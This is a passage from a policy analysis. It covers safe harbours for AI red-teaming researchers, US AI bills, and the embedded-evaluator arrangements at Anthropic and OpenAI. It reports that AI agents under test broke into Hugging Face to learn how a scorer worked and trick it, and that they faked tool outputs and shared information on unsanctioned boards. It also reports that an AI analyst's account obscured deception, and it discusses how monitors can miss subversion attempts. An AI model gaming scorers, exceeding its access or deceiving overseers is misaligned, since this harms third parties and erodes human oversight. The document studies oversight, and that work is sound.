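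Shayne Longpre and colleagues described this problem in March 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had found what he called a visual plagiarism problem in Midjourney's model, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on the researcher's email address and credit card make it hard to open a new account.

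These cases do not show how common suspensions are. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who withheld most details to protect the researchers involved. The same group also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, but the sample leaves out everyone who dropped a study for fear of losing access.

A developer could also sue a tester who breaks the terms of service, which can be a breach of contract, and two federal laws might add to the claim. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A developer might argue that tricking a model past its safeguards exceeds authorised access. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in 2021, when it held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a police officer with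 access to a database did not break this law by searching it for an improper reason. A tester who keeps coming back under new accounts after a ban is probably more exposed, because the developer has plainly withdrawn permission.

The second law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could claim that its safeguards are such measures. Even a weak claim can stop a study, since few doctoral students can afford to defend themselves in court. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit. They also point out that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright case against it, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

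### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer "will not threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The developer treats their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, makes no claim under the DMCA, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, which is more than twice the EU Code's normal limit.

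The second promise is a technical safe harbour. A developer that has given up its right to sue can still close an account, so it also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal after a suspension, and to reinstate accounts it penalised wrongly. It may not restrict research for being "against the interests of our company", a rule that would have helped Southen.

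Neither promise protects researchers from criminal charges, because prosecutors decide whether to bring them. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. The department defines such research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which covers the cyber team's work but not the dialect bias team's. The department could also withdraw the policy. A company's permission would not protect researchers who run certain tests, because generating some images can be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues thought legislators might have to write protections for such work into law.

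Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour from security research to "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear what that phrase covered. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter in support. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the letter noted that AI safety research lacked the protections that security research on ordinary software already had. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who co-wrote the proposal, took the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for people who study AI safety.

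### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also tried to remove the risk under Section 1201. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from that section every three years, and security researchers had used the process before. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. They had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that they met the conditions for an exemption (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

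The Copyright Office refused the exemption. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office as Register of Copyrights, accepted that trustworthy AI matters but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem. She attributed the harm to researchers to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office, had made a different recommendation. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

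Perlmutter argues persuasively that an exemption from copyright law would not stop a developer from closing the cyber team's account, which is what the team has most reason to fear. But the refusal to grant an exemption doesn't establish that bypassing a model's safeguards is legal under Section 1201, so a developer could still sue and leave a court to decide. Researchers can request an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027, but they would need evidence that Section 1201 itself is holding back their work.

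### Safe harbours since 2025

Companies have continued to write safe harbour policies, mostly for security research. IBM (2025) protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed "to avoid any harm to individuals, the public, and IBM". IBM's wording closely follows the Justice Department's but adds harm to the company. IBM presumably means damage to its systems, but a company could read the phrase more broadly and argue that an embarrassing paper harmed it.

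OpenAI's page on reporting security problems has a similar focus. OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and invites them to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, with detailed rules in its bug bounty. A researcher who has found a way past the model's safeguards could reasonably ask whether this counts as a vulnerability. A researcher who has found that the model prefers applicants who write standard German would have more trouble fitting that finding into any of these categories.

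The most relevant new policy is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on 20 January 2026 by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations (HackerOne, 2026). It is a standard text meant to provide "clear authorization and legal protections" for people testing AI systems. According to CyberScoop, it is for those who study flaws in these systems, including unintended behaviours and outputs that can affect security. It is broader than IBM's policy, but adoption is still voluntary, and it protects testers only from developers that adopt it.

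HackerOne also updated its older safe harbour for security research in January 2026. HackerOne says the policy excludes research conducted for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, they should look to common best practices in security research. Those practices are fairly settled for software after decades of experience. Testers of AI models have much less guidance, and may disagree with developers even about whether to publish the prompts they used.

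In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" in their policies to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A tester could therefore follow every rule and still lose protection because the company disliked the result. Longpre and colleagues considered removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

### Conditions, and the problem of false researchers

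In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended safe harbours for both independent researchers and auditors, on these conditions:

- researchers follow rules of engagement that the parties know in advance, based on established practice in cybersecurity;
- they disclose flaws responsibly, do not take or misuse sensitive information, and do nothing that would break other laws;
- the protection covers both legal claims and account suspensions;
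- there is no blanket immunity, so in a dispute researchers must show that they kept to the conditions.

Brundage and colleagues were more cautious about shielding auditors from lawsuits. A company might sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price, and auditors have far less money than developers, so some would avoid the riskiest systems. But complete immunity could leave a gap in liability. If an immune auditor approves a safeguard that later fails, and the developer escapes liability by pointing to the audit, customers who lost money have nobody to sue. This is much less of a problem for independent researchers, because they do not certify products and customers do not rely on their approval.

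Developers can adopt most of these terms by contract without waiting for a law. They can publish permission to test, open a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate. The EU Code already requires signatories to make such a promise to the evaluators they admit.

The main objection to any safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. A court or reviewer judges their conduct afterwards. Someone who used a model to break into a hospital's network could hardly show that he followed the rules, harmed nobody and promptly reported the flaw, so his legal position would be the same as without the safe harbour.

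Reviewing a tester's conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans. A developer has to decide whether to block a request for an attack program when the request arrives, and a criminal and a researcher may type the same words. If the developer let through everyone who claimed to be a researcher, a later review could lead to the criminal's punishment but could not undo the attack. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways around this problem.

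One proposal is for universities and non-profits to approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Developers would not have to assess thousands of strangers, but a university that answers for misuse may turn down its more adventurous researchers. Developers could also choose only a few partners or leave out critical ones.

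The other is an appeal after a suspension, with published criteria and preferably an independent reviewer. The account would stay closed until the reviewer decided, so an appeal would not weaken a developer's defences and would be hard to refuse on security grounds. A slow appeal could still ruin an experiment, so the reviewer would need a deadline.

### Protection without a model to test

A researcher can have legal protection, technical protection or access without having the others. Suppose a developer adopts both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A cyber team testing its model no longer has to fear a lawsuit from the developer, and the developer will reopen the team's account if an automatic system closes it by mistake. But the team still uses the same product as every customer. It pays for each query, probably sees only a summary of the chain of thought, and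 has no helpful-only version for comparison.

A safe harbour also doesn't oblige the developer to keep the model available. If the developer retires the model halfway through a study, or if the developer or the government restricts a new model to selected organisations, the team may have nothing to test and no grounds for complaint under the policy. Even while the model is available, a safe harbour does little for a team that needs its activations, because it doesn't require the developer to provide them.

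Longpre and colleagues described the technical safe harbour as a precondition for wider research, regardless of any earlier, deeper or cheaper access developers might also offer. Recipients of research credits from OpenAI and Anthropic get free access but no exemption from the companies' usage policies.

A safe harbour is still valuable for the dialect team. The team can buy the access it needs, and its main worry is that the developer will object to thousands of artificial job applications or to the results. For this kind of study, legal protection provides most of the benefits of a right of access, though the team must still pay for its access.

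### What California and New York enacted

California came close to adopting the idea. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), supported a safe harbour for outside evaluators, like the one for people who test software security. It argued that thousands of people are willing to look for risks, many more than developers could hire. These volunteers are also more varied than the companies' own staff and have no commercial ties to the companies. The endorsement was not entirely independent, because Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal.

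The term "safe harbor" has two uses in American debates. In the report it means protection for researchers from developers, while in other proposals it means protection for developers from lawsuits, sometimes in exchange for submitting to an audit. A bill that contains the term may therefore do nothing for researchers.

California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risks, later in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended protecting both whistleblowers and outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers but contains no safe harbour for researchers. An outside researcher who demonstrates a catastrophic risk may therefore lose their account, even though an employee who is punished for reporting the same risk may have a claim against the company.

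SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law does not require them to involve any, so a company can comply by stating that it tested the model itself. The published documents help researchers choose what to test, and the reports may embarrass a company that never allows outside testing.

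New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In July 2025, while both measures were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that each would make major developers publish their safety and security protocols. An earlier version of New York's bill would also have required yearly third-party audits, but the enacted law does not.

The two states also define catastrophic risk narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that in both, it involves death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident". A cyberattack on a power grid could qualify, but a model that unfairly rejects job applicants one at a time would not. The laws are more useful to researchers who study deception, because developers must report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. However, these reports go to state officials, not to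 researchers who might want to reproduce the behaviour.

SB 53 also includes a plan, conditional on funding, for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law requires a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. CalCompute could help university groups run large open-weight models, but it would not give them access to any closed model.

California has since turned its attention to professional auditors. In October 2026 News From The States reported, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, that the state was among the governments that wanted mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

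A state could also pass its own safe harbour for researchers. For example, it could bar companies from enforcing terms of service that forbid good-faith testing and require them to hear appeals against suspensions. But researchers could still face claims under federal law, including the anti-hacking law and Section 1201, unless Congress changed it.

### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who would do the testing.

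The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the revised bill, verification organisations would carry out the independent evaluation. These organisations are closer to auditors than to academics with their own questions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so California could still add protections for researchers if the revision passed.

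Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent verification organisations. A university group might become one or work for one, but it would then be answering the regulator's questions about whether a model was safe to release, and this role would not help it with its own research.

The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators the deepest access of the three proposals, placing them inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work", in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The evaluators would be independent of the company but not of the government.

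Elsewhere, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Legislators willing to let an agency limit how fast a technology improves could easily let it order developers to admit a certain number of researchers, which would burden companies much less.

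The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could give developers a reason to admit fewer outside researchers or supervise them more closely, because a developer might have to pay if a model escaped from a university's test network and damaged another company's systems. A safe harbour for researchers would need to specify who pays in such a case, or it would create the kind of liability gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

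| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines models | What independent researchers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | The developer, and outsiders if it chooses | Published frameworks and reports; possibly public computing power |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | The developer, and outsiders if it chooses | Published safety documents |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | No role in the testing |
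| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | No role in the testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | No role in the testing |

The preference for auditors and officials extends beyond these bills. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups said that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". They also listed whistleblower protections as deserving attention, but did not mention a safe harbour for researchers.

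Congress has good reason to put auditors first, because it wants to know whether a model is safe before its release and can't rely on professors to study the right model in time. But auditors work through a list of known risks, and independent researchers often show that the list is incomplete. Protecting these researchers would also cost the government very little, since it would need no new agency or testing staff.

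None of the three proposals is likely to become law soon. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Its sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text, which gives researchers a chance to propose a safe harbour, a right of access or both.

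## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While members of Congress were drafting plans to place government evaluators inside AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside evaluators of their own choosing. These embedded evaluators are employed by another organisation but work inside the developer and use some of its internal systems. They can learn how the company trained a model, what its monitoring caught and what its engineers think went wrong, information that API access does not provide. Both companies agreed to these arrangements privately, after a serious incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

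### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers their six days of work at OpenAI's premises.

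OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. According to METR (2026), the company invited the team back twice in August, first to explain how it had compiled the data, and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team's second draft pointed out gaps. Without the return visits, the report would have relied on data that the team considered incomplete. But OpenAI chose to offer those visits, and the team had no way to insist on them.

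The team received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw chains of thought, and spoke to OpenAI's staff. The chains of thought were especially valuable because Hugging Face's own records could show an intrusion but not the reason for it. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the team found from this reasoning that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of AI at public prices to analyse the material, at OpenAI's expense. That is 400 times the largest grant in OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

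But the restrictions were severe. The team had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet OpenAI had disclosed that agents had been sharing information on unsanctioned message boards since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. The team therefore could not establish whether the attack was an isolated event or part of a pattern.

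The team also could not send prompts to the main model involved, which was unreleased. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access to the model, the team could have tested, for example, whether the agents cheated because some of their tasks were impossible, by removing those tasks, running the test again and counting how many agents still cheated. In the transcripts, it could see an agent conclude that its task was unsolvable, but could not test whether this caused what followed. Disabling a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, though a supervised experiment on an isolated machine might have been safe enough.

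The three-person team could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so it relied heavily on AI to read them. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, the team found an AI analyst's account of a malicious act substantially misleading because it did not make the deception clear. With more time, people could have checked more of these accounts.

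OpenAI could redact the report by Wijk and colleagues, who stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI. They did not see OpenAI's own 37-page report on the incident before it came out, and did not check its claims.

Greenblatt thought the data that OpenAI shared set "an excellent precedent for independent investigation". This is fair for the question the team could ask, since its 91 pages gave the public a far better account of the agents' motives than OpenAI's statements alone would have. They are much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the company picked the week and the agreed questions left out its own conduct.

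### What Amodei and Altman offered

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of pacing AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same on 12 September.

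The technical case for the idea is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. That is too late if the model can do damage while the company uses it internally. Such tests also leave out the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An embedded evaluator can get around this by reading records of the model's ordinary work inside the company. Apollo, which tests models for deception and scheming, hoped to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face attack in July supports it, because no test of a finished product could have caught what an unreleased model did.

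Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a vaguer commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor who works entirely off-site. On 22 September OpenAI set out four areas it wanted assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including time for the company to fix findings before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Time for fixes is a normal part of responsible disclosure, but it matters whether that time is limited. The EU Code normally sets a limit of 30 business days.

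### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the confidential material and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

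The fullest account of METR's terms is in a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but could require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR could publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thought they were justified, as long as it did not reveal the redacted information.

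Two METR publications of 5 November show what deep access can produce and how much of it the public gets to see. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data to examine the company's assessment of the danger that AI will take over much of the work of building better AI. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

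The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

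That is a better reason for withholding evidence than commercial secrecy alone, because if AI is making AI research dangerously fast, a detailed account of how Anthropic does it could speed up the rest of the industry too. But METR also reported that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A wide readership is most useful for this kind of evidence, because someone else may see an interpretation that both teams missed. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

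The redaction right was also broader than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, because the company could remove any non-public information from either November publication. The two publications may have come under a separate agreement, since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, the narrower redaction categories Anthropic had announced have not yet been tested in a difficult case.

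### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate job.

Apollo Research would send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests could not provoke such subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, would spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests measured what they should. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success, and could set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI had also agreed in outline to test the company's monitoring.

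Goodfire, an interpretability company, would study the internals of OpenAI's models. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box work on a closed model, so this is an advance in technical access. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and noted a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but its role is the least like an independent check among the four organisations.

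The published terms are detailed enough to set METR's arrangement at Anthropic beside two of those at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Team members whom OpenAI approves |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models and training versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests and transcripts |
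| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | On information from staff, unless Apollo can establish it independently | On results about internal-only models |
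| Right to publish | Its risk assessments and its opinion of any redactions | Two reports, including their limitations | One report, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI's restrictions on conversations depart most from what an employee would experience. Apollo may talk to staff the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, Huo reported. An engineer worried about a model is unlikely to raise it on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

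Apollo also may not publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the records and publish if it found one. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited its conclusions. The rule prevents a misheard remark from becoming a public accusation, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether employees' accounts of its mistakes are published.

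Transluce has a different problem, which it disclosed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It would study at least one internal-only model but could publish results only about released ones. If it found that only the internal model deceived its users, it could not publish that finding, even though embedding is supposed to expose this sort of danger. The full report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee.

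OpenAI pointed out to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told Huo that assessors could ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce confirms that it and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. A pilot can reasonably start small, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce said it did not have that. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He was still glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up.

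### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

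OpenAI's announcement supports each side in part. The company promised access to "selected" models, training versions and data for the first stage of the assessment, which leaves it a lot of discretion. But it also referred to models in the plural and listed monitoring systems and records of behaviour those systems had flagged. More importantly, Apollo cannot test its four claims on one part of one model's training. A clean result there would not show that another stage of training was clean. It would be even weaker evidence about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that is in records of what they did after training. Nightingale reached the same view in a memo quoted by Faisal, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

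Chen's word "initial" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI may widen the access. If it does, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Meinke's complaint led to the change or was premature. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so Apollo had accepted a compromise before the dispute began.

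Outsiders know about the quarrel because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the agreement. METR had no comparable right in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The right lets an evaluator warn readers that its evidence is thin, but it doesn't give the evaluator more evidence. Chen's reply suggests that using the right may harm the talks that could lead to more.

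### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Like those supervisors, the evaluators read internal documents, talk to staff and learn how the company operates when nobody is preparing for an inspection.

METR has none of the legal powers at Anthropic that bank examiners have at a bank. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, who can demand documents, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges argues that any authority METR has depends on the company's permission, which the company can withdraw, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The first objection is very hard to answer. Expelling METR would damage Anthropic's reputation, but Anthropic could gradually reduce METR's access with much less damage. Apollo's experience suggests how such a dispute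 might look from outside.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it publishes its work, so anyone can criticise its reasoning. Examiners report to their agency, and most of what they find stays confidential. A public evaluator without an examiner's powers is more like a well-placed journalist, and that may be the more useful model for judging the arrangement.

Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but these conditions don't rule out friendships.

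The objection has merit, but it would disqualify much of a small field, because the people able to judge a frontier model have often studied, worked or lived with the people who build them. METR's conduct in November is some evidence against it. METR questioned Anthropic's view of a safety threshold and said at the top of its assessment that the company had removed most of the best evidence. A captured evaluator would probably have done neither. Long placements could still weaken this independence, which is why bank regulators rotate their examiners. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, and such rules will matter more as evaluators start getting job offers from the companies they work in.

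### From access to evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator with an employee's access may not be able to say whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because an auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to check it. Companies do not yet make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape that control. A model may score well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. Cotra argues that until the science improves, the public should see the evidence about risk rather than rely on somebody's opaque judgement of it.

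Evaluators with access to transcripts can still miss many attempts at subversion. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts of a model's internal work and finds no attempts. If the transcripts are a random sample, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A company that runs the model a million times a day could still have up to 3,000 attempts daily. Reading more transcripts can lower that limit, but the calculation also assumes that the company did not choose the sample and that the evaluator would recognise subversion. The agents in the July attack tried to disguise evidence of cheating. Greenblatt reported that agents had deliberately faked tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the team saw were easy to spot.

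In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. Repeatability is the main weakness of embedding evaluators. A university team that doubts the result of a test run through an API can buy an account and repeat it. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun METR's analysis of redacted data, so a second opinion would have to come from another organisation that Anthropic admits.

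### What embedding does for open research

Embedded evaluators can help researchers who never get inside access. The July investigation described in detail how hundreds of agents cooperated and what they were trying to achieve, and a university group could now try to reproduce that behavior with open-weight models. Transluce's work may show which alignment tests are unreliable, and other groups could then stop using them. An evaluator who has seen a company's systems can also tell other researchers which records to ask for.

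But the arrangements do almost nothing for researchers with questions of their own. OpenAI picked the four organisations and focused their work on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That work would not help a team studying whether a model discriminates by dialect, and such a team could not apply to join. The same few evaluators also appear repeatedly. METR works inside both companies, has investigated OpenAI's worst known incident and reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so any blind spot it has would also limit what the public knows about both companies.

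Embedding could also displace open research by taking up the time of its few experts. An expert who spends four months inside OpenAI cannot do public work during that time and may leave with knowledge that confidentiality rules prevent them from using. This is reasonable if the work could not happen anywhere else, as with an unreleased model, but not if a researcher could answer the same questions with a helpful-only version and a few thousand dollars of credits.

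The political risk is greater. According to Faisal, OpenAI has opposed government-led oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered hosted evaluators as the alternative. A company could use the same argument against wider research access, and under the EU Code it might claim that its embedded teams already are the "adequate number" of independent evaluators. The AI Office should be slow to accept this. Measure 3.5 requires published criteria for applicants and a normal limit on publication delays, and a company that chooses its evaluators privately and decides what they may reveal about its internal models meets neither requirement.

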